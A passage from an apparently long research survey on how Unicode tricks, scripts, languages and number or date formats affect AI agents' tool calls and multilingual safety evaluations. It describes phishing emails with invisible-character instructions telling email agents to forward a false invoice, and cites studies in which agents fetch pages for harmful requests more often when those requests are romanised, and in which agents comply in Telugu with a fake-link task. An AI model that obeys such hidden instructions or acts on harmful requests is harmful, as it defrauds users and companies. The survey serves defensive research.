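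A smaller campaign did try to make agents act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarizes findings by the email security company Sublime Security, which observed the messages on 22 October 2026. They imitated invoices of about $88,000 from a cybersecurity firm and mostly went to financial controllers. The senders posed as the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, invented earlier correspondence, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

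The emails also contained an instruction written in the same kind of invisible characters as the loan emails. It told an agent to forward the message and the attached invoice to an accounts payable address at the recipient's company. Without paying anything itself, the agent could put the false invoice in front of employees or software that routinely process invoices, and the message would now come from a colleague.

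Sublime tested several models on the emails. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognized the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent reports no case of an agent forwarding the invoice, either in these tests or at a targeted company. The campaign therefore shows that attackers consider email agents worth targeting, but it does not show that the method works.

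Such attempts seem to be recent. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real emails was meant to make security tools classify a message as harmless. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, early October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Both companies sell protection against such emails, so they have an interest in publicizing the threat, though they also see far more email than most researchers do.

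### Accidents and attacks

An accidental look-alike character sends an agent to the wrong file or address only if the altered name exists. An agent that tries to read a file name with a Cyrillic C gets an error if no such file exists. An email to a mistyped domain usually bounces because the domain doesn't exist. An attacker can remove this protection by registering the look-alike domain or creating the file in advance.

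Writing is riskier than reading, because the agent may create a new "Appendix C" and save its changes there without getting an error. The closest documented case is Cursor's duplicate folders, though the difference there was between a curly and a straight apostrophe, which a reader can see on close inspection.

The evidence is better for deliberate use than for accidental use. Microsoft counted millions of messages, and Sublime described emails written specifically for agents. The accidental cases follow from how keyboards and file systems work, but the Appendix C example was constructed. Accidents could still be more common than attacks, since security companies look for malicious emails and have little reason to count mistyped letters.

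### Whether to strip invisible characters

A simple defense is to delete all invisible characters before the model receives the text. Trent recommends normalizing or stripping them. Microsoft advises removing them before email filters search for suspicious words, and cleaning text meant for AI assistants the same way.

Removing invisible characters damages text in real languages. Deleting the zero-width non-joiner turns the Persian for "a letter" into "names", and deleting the zero-width joiner makes Sri Lanka's name display incorrectly in Sinhala. The Welsh flag emoji also becomes a plain black flag. A filter can avoid most of the harm by using the cleaned text only for comparison, as Claude Code does with quotation marks. The problem is harder for an agent, because it works from the cleaned text. If a Persian user has files called "names" and "a letter" and asks the agent to delete "a letter",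 the agent would receive "names" instead.

Defenders can reply that not all invisible characters need the same treatment. The group used in both the loan emails and the October invoices has almost no everyday use apart from the three flags, so a harness can remove those characters everywhere else with little loss. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing joiners and non-joiners in identifiers only where a language needs them. In Persian, that means allowing a non-joiner only between letters that would otherwise connect. This rule would keep the file name "a letter" intact and still catch a stray non-joiner at the end of a word. The Consortium expects little overhead because these characters are rare.

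The general rules work better for some scripts than for others. Tamil needs a joining character in only one case, but the rules allow it in many others, where it usually makes no visible difference. The Consortium therefore suggests a stricter rule for Tamil that allows it only in that case.

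## Argument values in the wrong language

A correctly spelled name with no look-alike or invisible characters can still fail to match if the tool lists it only in another language or script. The call can then fail even though the model interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool.

### A forecast for Vienna

Suppose a user asks an agent in Russian for tomorrow's weather in Vienna, which Russians call Вена. The weather tool has a text field called "location" and looks up the value in a database that lists cities by their English names.

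| Value in the field | Language | Script | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | English | Latin | the right forecast |
| Вена | Russian | Cyrillic | no match |
| Vena | Russian | Latin | no match, or the wrong place |
| Wien | German | Latin | no match |

Writing the Russian name in Latin letters, as "Vena", changes the script but not the language. This may be the most dangerous choice, because Sweden has a village called Vena. If the database includes it, the agent will get no error message and will report the village's weather.

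If an agent looks up a city by a name the tool doesn't recognize, it usually gets an error or an empty result and can try again with the English name. Saving the name is riskier, as with look-alike file names. If the agent records a customer's city as Вена in a field that accepts any text, the save succeeds, but a later search for customers in Vienna will miss that person.

Many real weather services recognize city names in several languages, so a value that fails with one tool may work with another.

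### Requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo

Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, tested how often models make this mistake. They used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used English test of tool calls. Each task consists of one request and several tools to choose from. The tools and the correct values stayed in English throughout, while the requests came in three versions:

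- the English original;
- a full translation into Chinese, Hindi or Igbo, a language of Nigeria;
- a partial translation, which kept the words needed as argument values in English.

GPT-5 produced the translations, and speakers of each language checked them. The researchers then ran 13 models and counted a call as correct only if the tool's name, the field names and the values all matched the reference. They sorted the errors roughly by severity:

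1. The call has invalid syntax.
2. The call names the wrong tool or leaves out a field.
3. A value is in the wrong language. Its meaning may be right, close or wrong.
4. A value is in English but is wrong, imprecise or worded differently from the reference.

Full translation clearly increased errors in all three languages, mainly because models copied words from the request into the fields. Most of the copied values had the right meaning. Copying was most common in Chinese, less common in Hindi and rare in Igbo, where models more often misunderstood the request.

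Keeping the values in English removed most of the wrong-language errors. A model that fills a field by copying English words from the request produces a valid value. For several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, these partly translated requests caused fewer errors than fully translated ones, and in some cases no more than the English originals. Luo and colleagues conclude that, apart from this problem, many models understand the other languages about as reliably as English.

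The comparison probably overstates how well the models understand the requests, because the words left in English are often the most informative ones. Partial translation also keeps the exact wording that the scoring requires. Some languages have no exact equivalent of "queen-size bed", so the checkers accepted a translation meaning "a large bed". A model that faithfully wrote "large bed" would still fail, because the reference answer is "queen-size bed".

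Even without translation, exact matching led to substantially more errors when the researchers reworded the English requests or replaced words with synonyms. The models did not run the tools, so it's unclear how many of the rejected values would have failed in practice.

### What the workarounds recover

Luo and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining. The simplest, an instruction to pass all values in English, reduced wrong-language errors, but models followed it inconsistently. In the second, the model translated the whole request before choosing a tool. In the third, it translated only the values, just before the call.

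Translating the request first generally worked better, because the model could use the context. The Spanish word "banco", for example, can mean a bank or a bench, and a model that sees only the value can't tell which is meant. But no remedy brought performance back to the English level. Translation often changed the wording, so a wrong-language error became a wording error under the strict scoring. The remedies helped little for Igbo, because few failures involved the language of the values, and they sometimes increased errors.

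The model families also differed:

| Models | Behavior with translated requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, three sizes | few misunderstandings; most errors are values in the user's language |
| Llama 3.1, two sizes | wrong-language values and misunderstandings; the larger model follows the instruction to use English much better |
| Qwen3, five models | often keep the user's language; the instruction helps unevenly |
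| Granite 4, two sizes | good in English; the instruction helps little |

With partly translated requests, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse than the 8B version because it wrote whole numbers where the reference had decimals, an error unrelated to vocabulary. The researchers ruled out a fault in their parsing code but couldn't explain the error.

### When the user's language is correct

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, an August 2026 study by Amazon researchers, builds on the same leaderboard but counts values as correct only in the user's language, unless the tool requires another. If a Spanish speaker adds "pan sin gluten" to an order, that phrase is the correct value and "gluten-free bread" is an error.

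The study used 832 of 5,048 conversation turns. The researchers chose turns that had at least one translated value or on which a model had already made this error. The error rates therefore don't measure how often ordinary requests fail.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on Spanish examples with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate correct tool calls, and with reinforcement learning. The main reinforcement method, GRPO, has the model write eight calls for the same request and favors those with above-average rewards. The best reward scheme scored the language of each argument value separately, so a call with one Spanish value and one English value earned partial credit.

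The study's staged scores show where the calls went wrong. Each figure is the share of all test turns still correct at that stage, after a comparable amount of training:

| Stage | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that a call is needed | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses the right tool | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Fills in every required field | 91.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
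| Uses the right language | 52.3% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| Gets the whole call right | 32.3% | 40.4% | 51.5% |

Before training, the model lost 39 points at the language stage. The share of all failures that occurred there is:

(all fields filled − right language) / (100 − whole call right)

- before training: (91.5 − 52.3) / (100 − 32.3) ≈ 58%
- after GRPO: (91.9 − 74.5) / (100 − 51.5) ≈ 36%

The paper's figures show that training made language mismatch a smaller share of the failures. The paper nevertheless concludes that language mismatch becomes the dominant remaining failure after GRPO, at 47%, because it uses a different numerator, the gap between the last two stages. That gap consists of calls whose language was already right.

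Which training method did better depended on when training stopped. GRPO led in the table above, but when the researchers kept each model's best version on validation data, supervised training got 67.4% of calls right and GRPO got 55.3%. Another comparison in the paper lists a best GRPO result of 66.9%, so the size of supervised training's lead is uncertain. With mostly unfamiliar tools and a comparable amount of training, GRPO got 42.7% of calls right and supervised training got 26.8%.

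Supervised training lowered the model's score on English school mathematics from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 70.4%. Both methods also improved results in Italian, Dutch and French, which were absent from the training examples. The average share of calls that used the right language in these three languages rose from 45.6% to about 58% with either method.

### A convention the tool never states

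The two studies have contradictory rules for what counts as a correct call. Given the same Spanish request and the same English tool, "pan sin gluten" is right by Amazon's rule and wrong by the rule in *Lost in Execution*. Amazon's rule is also inconsistent for city names. Under the instructions for building the test set, they stay in English by default, but one of the paper's examples gives "París" as preferable to "Paris" for a flight destination.

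*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) tests 52 languages under a third convention, in which argument values must generally copy the exact words of the request, whatever its language. Nova Premier had the best average, with 34.05% of calls fully correct. Its scores ranged from 57.37% in English to 6.81% in Amharic. Choosing the tool was much easier than filling in the fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 picked the right tool in 86.6% of cases but got the whole call right in only 27.1%. The low English scores suggest that the exact-wording requirement causes much of the difficulty, and Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that more lenient scoring could give much higher results.

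All this suggests that the fault often lies in the tool's unstated conventions. A text field called "item" doesn't show whether the shop's database lists bread in Spanish or English. The model can't see the database, so even perfect Spanish wouldn't help it choose the right language.

The Amazon results by type of field fit this explanation. Before training, the model used the right language for 92.3% of values in fields that listed the permitted options, compared with 61.7% for names and 48.5% for free text. But choosing from a list is also easier for other reasons.

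One objection is that a capable model should infer the convention. If the tool's description is in English and gives "Berkeley, CA" as a sample value, English city names are a sensible guess, while a text message to the user's mother should obviously stay in the user's language. If a search returns no results, the agent can try the other language, as a person would.

This is a fair standard for real agents, but these tests don't apply it consistently. After the Amazon researchers added a language instruction, they found that many of the remaining errors were English values written for tools documented in English. The same guess would have been correct in *Lost in Execution*. Neither study gives credit for a successful second attempt.

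Unstated conventions can't explain every error, because models also break rules stated in the prompt. When the Amazon researchers told the untrained model to preserve the user's language, the share of calls with the right language rose only from 52.3% to 59.9%. Kulkarni and colleagues got larger gains from a prompt that encouraged exact copying. With it, Claude 3 Opus, for example, went from 13.0% to 35.9% of calls correct. But that prompt also included a worked example and moved the syntax instructions, so the copying rule may explain only part of the gains.

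### Whole tasks in 23 languages

*BabelArena* (September 2026) avoids a single rule for all fields. Its makers adapted 699 tasks, such as ordering food and planning trips, into 23 languages and 15 scripts, which gives 16,077 test cases. They translated the tools, databases and grading instructions as well as the requests, and treated each piece of text in one of three ways:

- **Unchanged:** tool and field names, identifiers, codes, dates, and source material such as reference documents.
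- **Translated once and reused:** cities, products, weekdays and other values that must match across the task.
- **Translated freely:** instructions, policies and descriptions.

Under this rule, Vienna becomes Вена in the Russian request, the database and the expected answer, so a model that copies the name succeeds. In a trial with 40 tasks in Chinese, translating each text independently broke references in eight tasks. Reusing translations reduced this to three, and further checks by models and people reduced it to one. A company that translates its own tools piecemeal could therefore make an agent fail even if the agent copies every value perfectly. The rule leaves dates unchanged, so the benchmark can't show much about regional date formats.

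All five models completed fewer tasks in languages with less training text:

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% |

The researchers had Gemini 3.7 Flash label the main error in 1,600 failed agent attempts at service tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete results made up 46–58% of each model's failures. Tool errors and unproductive loops made up larger shares of the failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese.

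Only 3–5% of each model's failures were mainly language problems. Most of these involved misuse of tools, such as values in the wrong language, and Tamil had the most. The language category also includes corrupted script or encoding, so that was the main cause of at most about 5% of any model's failures. Wrong-language values seem much less important here than in *Lost in Execution*. Here the models are newer, the tools match the user's language, and an agent can recover from a failed call. The labels also record only the main error in each attempt, so they miss wrong-language values that contributed to a failure without being its main cause.

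Low-resource languages also used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as English on the same service tasks, although the number of turns was similar (0.97 to 1.16 times). The increase therefore came mainly from the text itself taking more tokens, as with Greek.

On shopping tasks, agents did more work in low-resource languages than in English. The search tool matched words in the query with words in a translated product catalog. In low-resource languages, 54–69% of searches found nothing, compared with 6–17% in English. In one Telugu task, Qwen 3.8 Max began with English search phrases, which returned nothing. It eventually found the products with Telugu phrases and completed the task, but needed 201 tool calls, compared with 25 for the English version.

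The Telugu case reverses the Vienna example, because here English was the wrong language. The tools and the catalog were in Telugu, so the case also suggests that a capable model won't always infer the convention. A search can also come back empty when the query is in the right language. If it compares whole words, it can miss a product because the query uses a different grammatical ending.

### Translating the tool descriptions

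In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, independently varying the language of the request, the tool definitions and the general instructions. An Arabic request lowered accuracy by an average of 5–10%, whether the tool definitions were in Arabic or English. In matched comparisons, the English request did better in 350 cases and the Arabic one in 10, with 32 ties.

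Translating the tool definitions into Arabic also made performance worse. English definitions did better in 322 comparisons and Arabic ones in 37. Kubrak and colleagues suggest that the models match requests to tools essentially in English. Poor translations could also contribute, because the researchers translated the material automatically with little human review. They don't separate wrong-language values from other errors.

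*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated customer-service tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Chinese in stages. Average success was 0.62 in English, 0.61 when only the conversation changed language, and 0.51 when the tools, policies and databases changed too. The harness converted translated values back to English before each call, so a value in the user's language would not normally cause a failure. Errors in argument values were uncommon in the fully translated tasks, at 0.91 per 100 agent turns, while missed actions and violated guidelines each occurred more than six times per 100 turns. In long tasks, agents can therefore perform much worse in another language even when software converts the argument values for them.

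In another test, the conversation stayed in English while the tool descriptions used up to five languages at once. Nguyen and colleagues report that success fell from 0.68 to 0.55, mostly after they added the first extra language. The size of this drop is doubtful because the paper's English results for the same two models average only about 0.58, which would make the loss about 0.03.

### Script or language

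None of these studies tests one language in two scripts, so none isolates the effect of script. Some do show that language matters even when the script stays the same. The reported Amazon results cover only languages written in Latin letters. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which has agents buy soccer tickets in six European languages, is also limited to Latin letters, and even the strongest models performed noticeably better in some languages than in others. *MAPS*, which also includes other scripts, finds larger losses when more of the input is translated, but these could come from the language, the script or both.

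Other results suggest that an unfamiliar script is not the main obstacle. In the fully translated tasks of *SEATauBench*, Chinese had the highest success rate (0.58) and Thai the lowest (0.45), and the three languages written in Latin letters fell in between. In *MASSIVE-Agents*, Llama 3.1 405B with the more detailed prompt did best in Thai (58.6%) and worst in Welsh (17.3%). Script alone can't explain why Thai came last in one benchmark and first in the other, so the task, the model and the scoring must matter too.

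In the remaining comparisons, script and the amount of training text vary together. All eight low-resource languages in *BabelArena* use non-Latin scripts, so their lower scores could come from either. In *Lost in Execution*, Igbo had the fewest wrong-language values and was also the only translated language in Latin letters. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to copy words from a language they have seen little of. But names such as New York are often the same in Igbo and English, so copying them would cause no error.

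Serbian would allow a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Vienna, for example, is Беч in Cyrillic and Beč in Latin. A tester could measure the effect of the script by sending the same request in both alphabets, then measure the effect of the language by comparing the Latin version with English. The test would need one tool that accepts only "Vienna" and another that accepts only the Serbian name, with each tool's rule stated in its description. Otherwise a model could score well by always writing English.

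## Whether safety evaluations test these conventions

A company that plans to offer an agent in Serbia, Japan or Brazil will probably look at safety evaluations first. These test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, ignores instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and avoids causing accidents. Several public evaluations now do this in many languages, and four of them show how much testers change besides the language. None of the four isolates the effect of a number format, a date format or an emoticon, although one changes the script separately.

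### Four multilingual evaluations

*MAPS* translates four English benchmarks for agents into 11 languages. Of the 805 tasks, 400 come from the Agent Security Benchmark, in which an attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools. The rest are 165 research questions, 140 mathematics problems and 100 software tasks. *MAPS* translates only the requests and leaves the tools and documents in English, on the grounds that this is the usual situation for people who use agents in other languages.

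Government AI safety institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom have run joint tests through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarizes a language exercise that mainly checked written answers. In the same exercise, one model also attempted 40 cybersecurity tasks as an agent, and Japan and South Korea translated the material for these tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

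*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied a narrower situation, in which a user makes a harmful request and supplies the address of a web page that would help with it. The agent first decides whether to fetch the page and, if it does, then decides how to answer.

| Evaluation | Languages | Tasks | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
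| *MAPS* | 12 | 805, of which 400 test security | GPT-5-mini for the security tasks | attacks succeed in 32.7% of cases in English and 47.3% on average in the others |
| Language exercise | 10 | about 6,000 newly translated prompts; 40 agent tasks | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | human reviewers find errors in the automatic grades, for example in Telugu and Farsi |
| Agent exercise | 9 | 156 per language | two unnamed models | safe behavior in 33–57% of tasks for one model and 14–35% for the other, depending on the language |
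| Nawal and colleagues | 7 | 296 harmful requests | ten | agents fetch the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% on average in the others |

### Differences between languages

The attack success rates in *MAPS* show no obvious pattern by script or writing direction. Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 57.0% of cases in Brazilian Portuguese but 39.2% in Spanish, although the languages are closely related and share an alphabet. Arabic and Hebrew, which are written right to left, had rates of 42.5% and 40.5%, close to German at 40.0%. The ranking also depends on the model. Chinese had the highest rate with GPT-5-mini (58.7%), but with Qwen2 7B it was the only language with a lower rate than English.

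The paper is also unclear about what language the attacks were in. It says in one place that the researchers preserved the attack text exactly, and in another that direct translations of English attacks were enough to make agents misbehave. If the attacks stayed in English, the translated tasks mixed two languages, which could itself affect how agents behave.

The agent exercise produced an even less regular pattern. The agents behaved slightly more safely in English overall, but only the larger of the two models showed this advantage. One task was to pose as a phone company employee and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu. But each model attempted each task only once per language, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

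Part of these differences may come from the translation rather than the language. *MAPS* also tested translating the requests back into English before the agent saw them. Attacks then succeeded in 40.4% of cases, down from 47.3% but still above the 32.7% for the original English. Because the agents were reading English in this test, the remaining gap more likely comes from changes to the requests during translation. The paper instead attributes it to deeper limits in how agents reason across languages.

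Nawal and colleagues ran the same check on four commercial models. These fetched the page for 39.1% of the original English requests:

| Language | Request in that language | Same request translated back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |

In Igbo and Swahili, translating back removed most of the increase, so the language itself mattered. In Chinese it removed none, so the small increase there may come entirely from changes in wording. A translator can also change how dates and numbers look.

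### What translators did with names, dates and numbers

The translation software used for *MAPS* skipped code, web addresses and equations, and the instructions for mathematics problems required every number inside a formula to stay the same. The paper gives no rule for numbers or dates in ordinary sentences. In one published example, the English question contains the date 08/21/2023, while the Japanese version puts the year first and follows each number with the character for year, month or day. The translation therefore changed the date format as well as the language, and made the date clearer. Neither version could have exposed an agent that confuses days and months, because no month has the number 21.

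Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged that 94.2% preserved the question well enough to answer it, with the lowest share in Japanese (88.1%). The reviewers also rated formatting, but their instructions concerned formulas, variable names, units and structure, so they could give full marks to a German sentence with an English decimal point.

The reference answers raise a similar problem. The main text says they were the same in every language, but the appendix says the expected outputs were translated. If the references stayed in English notation, an exact-match scorer could reject a correct German answer because of its decimal comma.

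In the agent exercise, the institutes translated the tools as well as the tasks, and each team adapted the material to local practice. The Farsi team kept email addresses, passwords and file names unchanged but wrote personal names in Persian script. The Hindi team replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one, and replaced some references to IBANs, the account numbers common in Europe, with references to India's UPI payment system. These changes make the tasks more realistic for Indian users, but they also mean that the Hindi and English tasks differ in more than language.

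The exercise did uncover one fault that affects argument values. The Telugu team wrote names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but the agents sometimes converted them back into Latin letters, and the lookup failed. In a Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while another kept them and succeeded. The Hindi team suggests that translated tests should avoid exact matching. This would make it easier to measure whether an agent refuses a harmful request, but it would also hide a fault that users would still encounter with any address book that requires an exact match.

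The exercise could hardly have found a misread amount, because all the tools were simulated. A simulated payment tool that simply confirms the payment can't show whether a bank's software would read "1.500" as one and a half. The judges assessed the agent's tool calls and final answer from the record, so they would have had the same difficulty as the bookkeeper on the approval screen. The only date problem Seah and colleagues mention is that models sometimes assumed a date several years in the past when Korean requests used words like "currently". That problem comes from a gap in the model's information, not from how people write dates.

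### One language in two scripts

Nawal and colleagues come closest to testing a writing convention by itself. They measured two rates:

- admission rate = P(the agent fetches the page)
- harm rate = P(the answer is harmful, given that the agent fetched the page)

Requests in another language raised the admission rate in all ten models on average. Translating only the web page did not consistently change the harm rate. Requiring the answer in the page's language raised the harm rate in the four commercial models from 50.3% to 57.4%.

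When given harmless requests to summarize the same pages, the commercial models fetched the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so a greater readiness to use tools does not by itself explain the higher admission rate. The gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 percentage points in English to 22.0 in Igbo, which means the models distinguished between them less well in Igbo.

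The researchers then rewrote the Chinese and Hindi requests in Latin letters without translating them. The commercial models' average admission rate rose from 43.9% to 74.4% for Chinese and from 43.4% to 69.7% for Hindi. Switching from English to Chinese characters had added only about five points, so the script mattered far more than the language for these models. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose the most, from 23.6% to 81.0% in Chinese, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by only about seven points in either language.

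The paper uses this result only to show that the original scripts don't explain the higher admission rates, but the result also supports a stronger conclusion, that the choice of script can change whether an agent acts on a harmful request. How far this applies to real users is less certain, because Chinese speakers rarely write whole requests in Pinyin, the standard romanization, and the Hindi version used ITRANS, a technical scheme that differs from the spelling people use in casual messages. Many Chinese characters also share the same Pinyin spelling. The models may simply have understood the romanized requests less well, and the study gives no comprehension scores for them.

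The study also varied the web address in 14 ways, for example by changing its ending or naming the harmful subject, while keeping the page the same. Four small models fetched the page for 60.9–68.5% of harmful requests, depending on the form of the address. Testers could vary a date or a decimal mark in the same way with little extra work.

### Failures that count as safe behavior

A fault caused by a writing convention can even improve an agent's safety score. In the agent exercise, an agent passes a test with planted instructions if the attack fails. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to send money to a person whose name is in Persian script. If the agent converts the name into Latin letters and the lookup fails, no money is sent, and the evaluation may record that the agent resisted the attack.

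The Farsi team found that both models did better on safety in Farsi than in English when the tasks came from well-meaning users, including tasks with planted instructions. The team suspects that the models were less able to carry out the attacker's instructions in Farsi, because many more tool calls failed. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

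Nawal and colleagues measured the problem directly in four small models. The models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the English requests for which they had fetched the page, and to 52.7% on average in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they behaved better, because they could state the goal of only 10.0% of the Igbo requests, compared with 99.2% in English. When they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated review classed only 17.9% of their harmless answers as refusals. In most of the others, the models gave unusable output or blamed difficulties with the language.

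Grading also adds noise. In the agent exercise, one judge model disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Farsi team adds that text direction caused no problem for software but made mixed text and code much more tiring for people to check. Human graders also differed from one another. On 25 English tasks from well-meaning users, the Japanese team reports a pass rate of 28% for the weaker model, while the Australian team reports 12%. Four tasks account for the whole difference, which is larger than many of the differences between languages.

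### Which conventions the evaluations cover

| Feature changed | *MAPS* | Language exercise (official summary) | Agent exercise | Nawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language of the tools | no | not stated | yes, in part | in a separate test |
| Script, within one language | no | not stated | no | yes, for Chinese and Hindi |
| Digits and separators | fixed inside formulas; otherwise not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
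| Date format | changed in at least one translation; no rule stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Full-width characters | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Text direction | only together with the language | only together with the language | only together with the language | no; all run from left to right |
| Emoticons and tildes | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
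| Machine's locale | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

A feature marked "not stated" may still have changed. A Japanese translator may have typed full-width digits, and translation software may have put decimal commas into German sentences. Such changes would make the test more realistic, but nobody could tell which failures they caused. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has an annex of translation guidelines, so translators in the language exercise may have had rules on these features.

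The agent exercise also included a cybersecurity part, in which two models attempted 119 tasks while testers changed one setting at a time. They varied the randomness of the output, the number of attempts, the limit on text length, the instructions and the available tools. They did not vary the machine's locale, although doing so would have required no translation.

The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), goes beyond language and warns that idioms, local institutions and regional norms can obscure what is harmful. That warning is about what a request means in a particular place, whereas a decimal comma affects what software does with a request but not whether the request is harmful.

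### The argument from missing coverage

The case for concern has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Writing conventions can change what an agent does.
2. Public safety evaluations mostly hold these conventions fixed, or let them change together with the language.
3. A good result is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will behave for people who write differently.

Good evidence supports the first premise as a claim about what can happen. Models have put parts of emoticons into delete commands, and swapping the decimal point and comma sharply lowered their arithmetic accuracy. How often this leads to harm in ordinary use is unknown.

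The second premise holds for the four evaluations above, though the script test is a partial exception. It also holds for *BabelArena*, which leaves dates unchanged. Developers may test more than they publish, so the premise covers only public evidence.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the kind of safety being tested. A request to write a phishing email is harmful whether its author uses a decimal point or a comma, so a test of refusals probably carries over from one number format to another. The results for Chinese and Hindi in Latin letters suggest more caution in assuming the same about scripts. The conclusion is strongest for accidents, in which a well-meaning user asks for something harmless and the agent does something else. Only part of the agent exercise tests for such accidents, and the tasks in that part involve missing details or private information, not writing conventions.

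### How rare the cases are

One objection is that few requests contain a confusing tilde or an ambiguous date, so the gap hardly affects an agent's overall safety. If w is the share of requests with such a feature, f₀ the failure rate without it and f₁ the failure rate with it, then:

overall failure rate = (1 − w) × f₀ + w × f₁

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 2%, f₀ is 1% and f₁ is 30%. The overall failure rate is then about 1.6%, not much worse than the 1% that an evaluation without the feature would measure. But some users encounter the feature far more often than others. A German bookkeeper writes amounts with a decimal comma all day, so for that person w is close to 100% and the failure rate is close to 30%.

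Rarity also makes the fault hard to find by chance. If 1% of ordinary tasks contain an ambiguous date, a set of 156 tasks has a 21% chance of containing none (0.99^156 ≈ 0.21). The set will usually contain only one or two such dates, and a single failure on them would look like noise.

The objection is stronger for some conventions than for others. A stray Cyrillic letter in a file name does harm only in unusual circumstances, but millions of people use non-American number and date formats every day.

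### Whether newer models ask

Some models ask for clarification when a request is unclear, but they don't do so reliably across languages. In the *OmnilingualGAIA2* task about the two American contacts, the agent deleted both without asking when the request was in Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian, which don't mark "my contact" as singular. The Korean team in the agent exercise also noticed that agents asked for clarification or confirmation more often in English, while in Korean they tended to carry out the task directly.

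The agent exercise also included vague requests, such as sending information to a name that several people share. An agent could pass by asking for clarification or by completing the task without harm. On the tasks from well-meaning users, the Japanese team recorded pass rates of 68% in English and 72% in Japanese for the stronger model, and 28% and 35% for the weaker one. In the emoticon study, models rarely asked for clarification, but their instructions discouraged it.

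The newest models may well do better, and a test with an ambiguous date would show whether they do. But a model can't request clarification about an ambiguity it hasn't detected, or about a change that other software makes after the model has written a correct tool call.

### Whether permissions limit the damage

Of the three objections, the one about permissions is the strongest where the worst accidents are concerned. An agent confined to one project folder can't delete the user's home directory, however it interprets a tilde. The agent exercise used few safeguards to expose the models' own weaknesses, so its low pass rates overstate the danger of a well-protected product.

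Outside filters can also help against malicious users. A small safety model flagged as harmful 99% of the fraud requests in Telugu and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, though the team doesn't report how often it flagged harmless requests. Such a filter screens for harmful intent, which is absent when a bookkeeper wants to pay a print shop.

Permissions are less useful when the agent is allowed to perform the action but gets a detail wrong. A spending limit of 1,000 euros would stop a payment of 12,345 euros that should have been 123.45, but not a payment of 1.50 that should have been 1,500, because 1.50 is under the limit. An agent with permission to book hotels can book the wrong month, and one with permission to delete files in a folder can delete "report2" instead of the file whose name has a full-width 2.

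## Fixed formats, confirmation and testing as remedies

Permissions can't catch every wrong amount, so another check is needed before the money is sent. Changing the prompt or the model helps only in some cases. Worked examples improved arithmetic with unfamiliar separators, and training reduced the number of values written in the wrong language, but a warning about emoticons made almost no difference. Most published remedies instead change the software around the model.

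### Keeping the original text

A harness can convert full-width digits and similar variants to a standard form when the text arrives. Because this can destroy information, the safer design keeps the original and normalizes a copy. The harness can use the copy to check an amount, but it passes a file name to the tool exactly as typed and uses the copy only to detect a similar name in the folder. This design requires a separate rule for each tool field. Normalization also doesn't change "1.500", 03/04/2026 or Cyrillic look-alikes.

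Checks on file paths need similar care. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's tool server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It concludes that a check must examine the path in the same normalized form the tool will use. Claude Code already compares converted copies when it edits files, but nobody seems to have measured how many wrong tool calls this prevents.

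### Typed fields and standard formats

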